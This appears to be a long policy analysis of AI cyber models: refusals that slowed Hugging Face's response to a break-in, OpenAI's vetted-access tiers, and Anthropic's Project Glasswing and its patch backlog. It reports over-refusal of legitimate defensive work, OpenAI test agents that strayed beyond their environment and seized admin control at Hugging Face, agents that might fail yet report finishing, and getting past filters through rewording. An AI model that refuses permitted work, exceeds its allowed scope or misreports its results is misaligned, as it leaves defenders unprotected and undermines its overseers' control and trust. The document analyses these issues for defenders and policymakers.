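The refusals probably did moderate harm to Hugging Face, though its disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. The team recovered some of the intruder's logs only while ending the break-in, so the refusals may have delayed its assessment of the damage more than its effort to remove the intruder. Hugging Face also had the staff and computers to run a large model at short notice.

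Hugging Face managed to switch to another model, but a small hospital probably could not, so Hugging Face's experience may understate how much refusals hinder such organizations. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises security teams to plan for refusals when they choose their tools.

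Wrong refusals may do more harm when the defender is an AI agent. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a question or do the work by hand, but an agent might fail and still report that it had finished. Telling the agent that it is authorized to analyse threats could make refusals more likely, if newer models react to such claims as the 2024 models did.

Willison (2026), a software developer and commentator, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure software. Hugging Face similarly complained that its attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while filters blocked the company's own work. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

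The complaint about the refusals is fair, but the comparison with the attacker is weaker than it seemed at first. Hugging Face made the comparison without knowing who the attacker was. It suspected either an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated. In fact, the models' own developer had reduced the safeguards for a test. We can therefore learn very little from the incident about how easily criminals can find an equally capable unrestricted model.

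Some evidence also favours filters. OpenAI found that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged the high-risk answers in the ExploitGym test. The kind of filter that obstructed the investigation might therefore have prevented the attack. But OpenAI reached this conclusion afterwards, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its tests. Switching the filters on would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do without them.

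A single incident also can't show how often filters block defenders or how many attackers they stop. There is at least one similar report from the same summer. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a software team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker. Refusing such a scan is a more worrying mistake than blocking live attack code, because checking a program for flaws is common defensive work and, by Linder's ratings, contributes little to an attack.

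Two reports aren't enough to establish a refusal rate. Campbell and colleagues measured refusal rates, including 18.9% for incident response, but they tested models that were two years old by the time of the break-in and counted vague advice as a refusal. Judging whether a filter is too strict requires a current rate of wrong refusals and the number of attacks the same filter prevents. AI companies are in the best position to collect both.

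### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most extensive changes were to how it contains models during tests. It blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research prototype and removed Artifactory from the test environment. These changes do not make a commercial model less likely to refuse a defender. To address refusals, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users, but Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with another model.

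Anthropic also relied on checking users. In October 2026, it split its *Cyber Verification Program*, which had offered a single level of access, into three levels. The most widely available one explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Users who have not applied can still ask for code reviews and help with patches, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt them if they try to analyse malware. The company aims to decide on applications for the basic level within two days. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrative control at Hugging Face, so a defender would need to apply before an attack begins. Even after approval, the filters may sometimes block work that users are allowed to do.

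## Vetted access to cyber models

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hugging Face joined after the break-in, is an example of *vetted access*, in which a company gives a stronger or less restricted model only to users whose identity and work it has checked. Vetting lets the company ask for evidence and partly establish in advance whether a user is a defender, whereas a refusal rule must be applied within seconds, based on the wording of a request.

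In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described the programme as a pilot. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer refusals, and a few organizations would get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software.

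### The three levels of May 2026

On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access.

| Level | Users | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Anyone | General work and programming, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, ranking vulnerabilities by urgency, analysing malware, testing patches |
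| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, with stronger verification and account controls | Penetration testing, red teaming (imitating a real intruder), proving under controlled conditions that a flaw is exploitable |

The company illustrates the access levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit and a file explaining it. At the default level, either the user gets a warning and an invitation to apply for Trusted Access, or GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a website runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

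The user then asks each model to test the exploit on a live website by making the site run a command that reports its operating system. The command is harmless, but a stranger who can run it on someone else's server can often run harmful ones too. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests ways to check for the flaw without attacking. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a program that looks for the weak point at a given web address, attempts the exploit and records the result. In OpenAI's example, it tries the program on the practice server and breaks in.

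The request for a live test doesn't identify the owner of the website. Both models received the same request, so their answers differed because of what OpenAI had already decided about the account.

To decide whether to grant access, OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, its security skills and its planned defensive work, and for information that helps verify them. Approval is not automatic, and buying a contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

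Approved users still get some refusals. OpenAI says its safeguards continue to block malicious activity, in which it includes stealing credentials, evading detection, keeping access to a compromised system, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. A red team may do several of these things with its client's permission, because a test without password theft or evasion is not very realistic. The model and its filters therefore still have to distinguish attacks from authorized tests, although vetting provides more information about who is asking.

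### From more permission to more ability

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. The company did not intend the first preview to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, or expect it to do better on every security test. The access levels therefore differed much more in which requests the model would accept than in how capable it was.

Vetting offers limited protection because the publicly available model already had the ability to write the React exploit, behind its refusals and filters. Someone who found wording that got past them would not need to pass an identity check. A company can avoid this weakness by withholding its strongest model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, but then most defenders can't use it either.

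In August, OpenAI reorganized the programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers more specialized work, such as penetration testing, under closer control. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, at about the same time.

Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November for selected Red customers. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* gives results from two new tests. The first used known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber solved 95% of the tasks, while OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all of them even with Blue access. This result reflects a difference in permission and doesn't measure how many tasks Astra could have solved. In the second test, the models looked for flaws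 in web applications without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra found 32.0%, which looks more like a difference in ability, though a few refusals could have lowered Astra's score. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model does better on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request".

So the top tier now offers more ability as well as more permission. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in its safety framework, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A malicious person who gets into this tier now gains more than they would have in May.

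OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals for cyber defenders published in October, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before strong offensive abilities become widely available. It proposes that governments require AI developers, model hosts, businesses that offer models to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for more investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. If the window is as brief as OpenAI thinks, a slow application process leaves defenders less time to use the models before attackers have similar abilities.

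### Choosing how much to restrict

Trusted Access is a form of *differential access*, in which a developer chooses who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The developer has three broad options, which overlap.

| Option | What the developer does | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Releases the model openly, or encourages defenders to adopt it with subsidies and early access | Lower-risk abilities | Attackers can use it too |
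| Manage access | Checks users and controls which functions each can use | Medium-risk and some higher-risk abilities | Complicated to run, and fewer defenders adopt it |
| Deny by default | Admits only a few defenders, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring | The highest-risk abilities | Most defenders go without |

A developer deciding whether to restrict access to a cyber model first has to consider what the model can do now and what other people could build with it. If open-weight models can already do the same things, restricting access achieves little, and the developer may do more good by helping defenders adopt the model quickly.

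Access decisions also depend on how safely a defender could use a powerful model and how much other people rely on that defender. A large cloud company usually rates high on both. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have no security staff, so giving it a model that writes exploits could be pointless or even dangerous. A developer might instead give access to a security company that serves the hospital.

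The developer's goal can change who should get access first. If it mainly wants fewer flaws in widely used open-source software, it should start with the volunteers who maintain that software and the researchers who study it, even though few of them run critical systems themselves.

Even the strictest option gives some defenders access. A total ban would leave defenders unprepared for attackers who use an open-weight model, steal a restricted one or, in the case of some governments, build their own. A developer can also help organizations that don't have access, such as hospitals, by using the model to attack their systems at their request and telling them what weaknesses it found.

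OpenAI uses all three options at once. It promotes its default model to everyone, manages access to Blue, and came close to denying access by default in its first release of GPT-6 Cyber.

### What a check on applicants achieves

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted model and 1% of them are malicious. Vetting admits 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones.

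| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Admitted | 94,050 | 100 |
| Refused | 4,950 | 900 |

Malicious people make up one in 100 applicants but only about one in 940 of those admitted. But as with refusal filters, most of the people refused (about 85%) are honest, because so few applicants are malicious.

The 100 malicious users may still do a lot of harm, because one person can use an AI agent against many organizations, and an exploit that works on one copy of a program usually works on others. They may also be more dangerous than the applicants who were rejected. People with convincing false documents or a real job in security are more likely to pass, and they may also be the most capable attackers. If only 50 of the 1,000 malicious applicants could do serious harm and all 50 got in, the check would have prevented none of that harm, even though it stopped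 90% of the malicious applicants.

A stricter check would refuse many more honest applicants for each additional malicious one it stopped. One that admitted 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones would refuse another 50 malicious applicants and another 14,850 honest ones, or 297 honest applicants for each malicious one, compared with 5.5 for the first check. This is a good reason to have several levels, with the strictest check reserved for the few people who need the most hazardous functions.

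### Why identity is not authorization

Verifying a user's identity does not establish which systems they are allowed to attack. A penetration tester hired by a bank would pass any reasonable identity check, but their contract covers only that bank's computers. If they also target a rival bank, a model given only the two banks' web addresses cannot tell which one the contract covers. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse forbids dual-use work that is unauthorized or goes beyond the authorization given, but OpenAI still has to detect violations.

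A company could require proof of the owner's permission for each target, for example by asking the owner to put a code on the website. This would work fairly well for attacks on live systems. It would do much less to control exploit writing, because a tester can install FreeBSD on their own computer and has every right to attack that copy. The resulting exploit would also work on other people's copies.

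IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI also monitors whether a model's actions fall within the user's authorization. By default, Red customers who connect their own software to the models must do so from approved internet addresses. That rule makes stolen access harder to use, but it does not control which systems the user attacks.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that a researcher sets. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, testers placed other, easily attacked services near the real target. GPT-6 Cyber left them alone in 99.93% of runs without any extra safety instruction, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a large improvement in keeping a model from straying off its task, as OpenAI's own models did in July. But it doesn't stop a user who lies about the scope, because the model keeps to the scope it is given.

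### Small defenders

Jaya Baloo told Help Net Security that restrictions can widen the gap between organizations that can defend themselves and those that cannot. Small firms and public bodies lack the people and money that large companies and well-funded agencies can use to make up for a missing tool. Yet they might gain the most from AI, because it could supply skills they cannot afford to hire. Baloo adds that small teams maintain much of the software everyone else depends on. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) makes a similar complaint, welcoming a head start for vetted companies but pointing out that the open-source projects beneath their products "do not run on corporate defense budgets".

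OpenAI has put a lot of money into answering this objection. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. By April, a separate programme that scans open-source software for free had reached more than 1,000 projects. Maintainers in that programme can benefit without having to qualify as security professionals.

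OpenAI also tries to reach small organizations through security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that approved vendors could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell, an exception to the usual ban on such use. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. The partner keeps control of the model, agrees with the customer on what to test and reviews the findings. This suits a hospital without security staff, which would struggle to use the model alone. However, the hospital has to be a partner's customer, and OpenAI has to rely on the partner to confirm that the hospital owns the systems being tested.

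Money and partners do not help a defender who needs access immediately. In Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, two law students describe the case of OpenCode, a coding tool company that said in October it had been under attack for 48 hours. AI models helped at first, but then their filters started blocking the company's requests. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's programme before the attack began and happened to be accepted during it.

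The students propose an emergency service that would give victims of cyberattacks perhaps 72 hours of monitored access to models without the usual safeguards. The US government would help verify the victims. Its cybersecurity agency already knows nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organizations through a free scanning service, and since late 2022 it has sent more than 4,300 warnings to organizations under attack. The students expect the penalty for lying to a federal agency to deter impostors.

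This would fill a gap, and checking callers against an existing list is much faster than vetting strangers. But the penalty will not deter a criminal in a country that does not extradite, and 72 hours is far longer than OpenAI's agents needed to take control at Hugging Face. An intruder who controls a victim's email could also make the call in the victim's name. A safer version might offer only the functions that responders need most, such as analysing malware and decoding logs, and exclude attacks on live targets.

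### Would monitored general release work better?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Joshua Saxe objects to the restrictions themselves. Saxe thinks companies should make their best cyber capabilities widely available on their own servers, watch for abuse and respond to it quickly.

The argument against restricting access is that it mostly keeps good tools from defenders. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They also have more to gain, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization by traditional means. Attackers are unlikely to rely on a model whose owner is watching them when they can download an open-weight model that is only months behind and remove its safeguards.

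According to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch, some vetted security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers with unrestricted open-weight models. Astra refused every task in the test of known flaws, which suggests that they have a point. A defender may pass OpenAI's vetting and still get no help finding out whether a known flaw in their own copy of GitLab is exploitable.

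In the invented example above, general release would let in all 1,000 malicious applicants. If monitoring stopped 90% of them before they did any damage, 100 would remain, the same number as with the check alone, and the company would turn away no honest applicants. If the company used both, and monitoring worked equally well on the people who passed the check, ten would remain. Compared with monitoring alone, adding the check would stop another 90 malicious users and deny access to 4,950 honest people, or 55 for each malicious user stopped.

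Whether that is a good trade depends mainly on how many of the 90 would use an open-weight model instead, because the check achieves little if most of them would. The case for general release is therefore weaker for a new model that is well ahead of the open-weight ones, and strengthens as they catch up.

The assumption about monitoring is also optimistic. A company may need time to recognize an attacker from their requests, and closing the account cannot take back an exploit that the user has already copied, whereas vetting happens before the first request. Saxe is probably right that many attackers avoid monitored models, but the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 shows that some use them anyway.

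Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved existing methods of attack and that "the sky is not falling". Attacks got worse in the autumn. The article in Mint cites Microsoft's report that a group with links to the Chinese state used AI to attack hundreds of organizations. More attacks do not refute Saxe's proposal, though, because vetting cannot stop attackers who use open-weight models.

OpenAI's position is in between. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that the company's April action plan rejected restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners. The plan instead proposed levels of access that depend on a user's identity, purpose and security. Saxe would in effect give everyone something like the middle level. The dispute is about how much of the useful work should require vetting, and the answer can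 change. OpenAI said in May that it expected to broaden access as its ways of verifying users improved.

### Who counts as a defender

A company that vets its users also decides who may defend themselves with its best tools. OpenAI anticipated this objection in April and wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate" to make that decision centrally. It promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time.

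Whether someone is a defender is a less objective question than who they are. According to OpenAI's help page, approval also depends on risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. An applicant whom OpenAI refuses for lack of identification can send a better document, but it is much less obvious what an independent researcher should send to show that they would strengthen the community.

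OpenAI also chose the order in which groups gained access. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* lists governments, major security platforms, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups that OpenAI planned to add in spring 2026, and notes that the plan refers to the US "and its allies". By November, NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland had access, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

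It makes sense to start with such organizations because finding one flaw can protect millions of people. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already seen. OpenAI does not report whether its default model would have found the same flaws, so the case is better evidence for using AI than for restricting access to it in this way. A good researcher in a country outside the alliance might also have found them.

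Handing the decision to governments would not remove the problem. Leicht worries in *Locked Down* that restricting the best models to trusted partners concentrates power, and that control over the models could pass to intelligence agencies or political appointees. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and looks for solutions that also distribute some of the power. A vetting programme could do this by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. These steps would cost a company little compared with $1 billion in subsidies, although detailed reasons would also help malicious applicants improve their next application.

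### Stolen accounts

An attacker can avoid vetting by stealing an approved account. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) lists stolen accounts first in what attackers use while American defenders wait for authorization and procurement. Cory Ondrejka, a technology executive whose company builds military planning software, discloses a commercial interest in the access rules.

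In the illustration, the check admitted 94,050 honest people. If thieves took over 0.1% of their accounts in a year, malicious users would gain about 94 accounts, nearly doubling the 100 that got past the check. A stolen account also has a history of honest work, which could make misuse harder to recognize. As a programme grows, account theft may matter as much as false applications.

OpenAI therefore made account security a condition of access. Since 1 June, individuals who use its most permissive models have had to turn on stronger protection against phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into revealing their login details. Organizations can instead confirm that their own login systems have such protection. This requirement and the rule about approved addresses make a stolen password much less useful. They do less to stop an intruder already inside a defender's network or an employee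 who misuses their own account.

Catching those people requires monitoring, which many defenders have reason to dislike. Their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a store of such requests would be very valuable to a thief, so some customers want OpenAI to keep no record of what they send. IT-Administrator describes a compromise for GPT-6 Cyber, in which customers whose requests OpenAI does not retain generally have to keep encrypted logs in their own storage for 30 days. Automated checks search the logs for misuse, and OpenAI's staff do not see the requests or the answers. But if the checks flag something ambiguous, such as an exploit for a system that may not be the customer's, the customer is probably the only one who can explain it.

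## Project Glasswing and the gap between finding and fixing flaws

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted its cyber models. In April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The plan was for them to repair the worst flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

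In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to reach the same level soon. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

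In June, the company announced about 150 more members (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It has since produced newer Mythos models, one of which became temporarily unavailable under US export controls.

### How far ahead the model was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where taking full control requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

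Nobody was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Mythos Preview's lead on this test was short. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model took over the network in six of ten attempts. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three, matching the first version of Mythos Preview, and by early May OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 to anyone, with safeguards.

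Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice. No other model did this with any of the flaws in the standard set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, but the academics who built the test verified the results. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, mostly about exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

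It is much less certain that the model was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But the organizations may have found more because Anthropic was paying for them to look. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, but it suggests that defenders could have found many of these flaws without Mythos Preview.

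If so, Anthropic was mainly withholding the ability to write exploits, which defenders such as the FreeBSD researchers also need. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software is widely used, as saying a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer".

### Four steps for a defender, two for an attacker

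Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. A defender has to find it and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write a patch, which is a corrected version of the code. Users then have to install the patch, and until they do, their computers run the same faulty program. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit.

Publishing a patch can increase the risk to people who haven't installed it. An attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was. This used to take expertise that few people had. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix.

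In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI shortens that delay. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the Firefox browser, without the official descriptions of the flaws. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes in its source code before sending them to users, and for these patches the median gap was 19 days.

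The researchers then tried 21 patches for Windows, whose source code is secret. The model wrote eight exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control, for an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update system for company computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

These tests were easier than a real attack. Xiao and colleagues used Firefox's code-running engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to choose targets and avoid detection. Anthropic's best public model at the time, with its safeguards off, wrote two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows one, so in June most attackers could not have done what Mythos Preview did. Once they have comparable models, a user who installs patches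 two weeks late will be in much more danger.

The head start also has to be long enough for defenders to repair nearly all the flaws they have found. Suppose attackers eventually get a similar model and use it to find ten of those flaws. If defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws they found, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of the ten works. If they have repaired 99%, the chance is about 10%. Much of the protection therefore comes from the last repairs. This calculation overstates the risk from attacks that need several flaws in a row, such as the four that Mythos Preview combined in one browser exploit, because repairing any one of them breaks the attack.

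This example assumes that attackers would find the same flaws as defenders. If they found different ones, repairing the defenders' list would protect people much less. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides some evidence of overlap, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Patrick Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and exploits.

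### Where the flaws got stuck

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

The record is fuller for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed the following counts on 2 November.

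| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%, of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That percentage may be unfairly low, because the reports sent without review may include false alarms that need no patch. Maintainers had patched at most 34% of the reviewed reports, even if all 629 patches were for those.

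The table stops at the third of the four steps, so it omits installation, the step that actually protects people. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed the patches, but it gives no figure for how many have.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Garrity reached a harsher verdict after reviewing the dashboard's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. Of the rest, it had marked 217 as fixed, reported another 4,866 to maintainers and not yet reported 193.

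Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of. Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%. The 4% figure is fairer because nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed most of those candidates, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about.

That is still far below the 12% on the dashboard. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the ledger reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which probably explains the gap. The window, normally up to 90 days, gives the maintainer time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. A recently patched flaw may therefore still appear in the ledger as merely reported. Between late August and early November, the ledger's count of fixed flaws rose by only 15, from 202 to 217, while the dashboard's rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The figure of 217 probably understates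 the number of fixed flaws by several hundred.

Even by the dashboard's figures, maintainers patched only about three flaws a day over those ten weeks. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. Many of them are recent, and some will turn out not to need a patch, so the actual delay may be much shorter. But in May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

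The backlog is also a hazard. In IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), Nick Reese of New York University said that spies and criminals would want the project's database of flaws, which he called "a big target". Until a finding's disclosure window closes, the ledger leaves out the affected project and the type of flaw, and shows only limited information such as dates, severity ratings and a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the finding. That check partly answers Schneier's complaint that the company was asking people to trust it, but outsiders can't judge for themselves how serious a flaw is until they see the details. The fingerprint also doesn't protect Anthropic's own copy of those details from theft.

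### What the year's figures say about attackers and defenders

The number of publicly recorded flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, as Garrity explained in August on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found were 10 or 20 years old, so recording them revealed a danger that already existed. The total also depends on how hard people look for flaws and how readily they report them. The rise therefore reflects faster discovery rather than an equal increase in danger, but defenders and attackers can both use the flaws that people discover.

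According to Garrity, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not grow over the same period, so the exploited share of recorded flaws must have fallen. That share can fall just because people record more flaws, even if attackers do as much damage as before. Researchers can also count only the exploitation that someone notices, and attackers may not exploit a flaw until the year after it is recorded. Counting exploits would not help much, because defenders write them too. IT Brew reports that VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 different flaws in 2025, but that total doesn't measure how many of them attackers used.

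The number of patches is better evidence that defenders can repair flaws on a large scale. According to Anthropic's May update, a release from Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own numbers to keep growing for some time. Both companies are Glasswing partners, but that does not show how much of the work depended on Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Palo Alto Networks also praised OpenAI's models for finding flaws. The number of patches also does not measure how many flaws remain or how quickly customers install the fixes, and until they do, attackers can study each patch for clues to the flaw it fixes.

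A rise in attacks would not show whether the head start was worthwhile. AISI warns that advanced AI can strengthen attackers as well as defenders, and attackers can use models other than Mythos Preview. Glasswing mostly targets previously unknown flaws, but attackers can often get in through weaknesses that ordinary precautions would close. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised organizations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. More attacks may not mean more successful ones. Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to no one.

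Garrity also objects that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing. This could mean that the flaws were not worth exploiting, as Garrity implies, or that maintainers fixed them in time. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether attackers tried to use the flaws after the patches came out, and how many computers were still unpatched at the time. They would learn much more about the offence-defence balance from these figures than from totals of flaws and patches.

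### Who becomes safer

The defensive benefit depends heavily on who owns the code and who updates it. Anthropic says businesses used one of its public models, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, most of which Mythos Preview had found. The two counts are only roughly comparable because they cover different kinds of flaw. Anthropic plausibly explains the difference by noting that the businesses were repairing their own code with their own staff, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers. In this case, having people available to make repairs seems to have mattered more than having the stronger model.

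Small organizations can benefit without access to the model. A clinic that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes automatically and only has to restart the browser. But the same clinic may also have a medical scanner that only its manufacturer can update, or that staff can take out of service only on fixed dates. Xiao and colleagues expect such devices, along with industrial control systems, to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

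Volunteer maintainers do much of the work that protects everyone else, and some asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. VulnCheck was hearing similar complaints from software companies' security teams. A maintainer who receives ten reports has to read all ten before knowing which to ignore, and the priorities in the reports are not always right. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In an early sample, outside contractors had agreed with Claude far more often than maintainers did. Maintainers may know better which parts of their code an attacker can reach.

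Anthropic has too few reviewers, and its response has moved more of this work to maintainers. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings no human has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 ready to report and 11 real but already known, and rejected one.

The maintainers of curl had a worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed but minor. Curl is an unusually hard case because so many people and tools have already searched it that few real flaws are left to find. A neglected project would probably get more accurate reports. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic intends the scanner for teams that already keep up with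 serious reports and have time for more. The projects with the least time therefore still depend on Anthropic's slower, reviewed reports.

### What money for repair would change

Anthropic's initial commitments were much larger for finding flaws than for fixing them. Participants can also use the $100 million in model credits to write patches, but only the $4 million in donations went to the organizations that support maintainers. The donations come to about $790 for each of the 5,087 flaws reported by November. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that pays for less than eight hours to understand a report, write a fix, test it and release it. Finding flaws can be cheaper. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 searching OpenBSD, another operating system, and got several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each.

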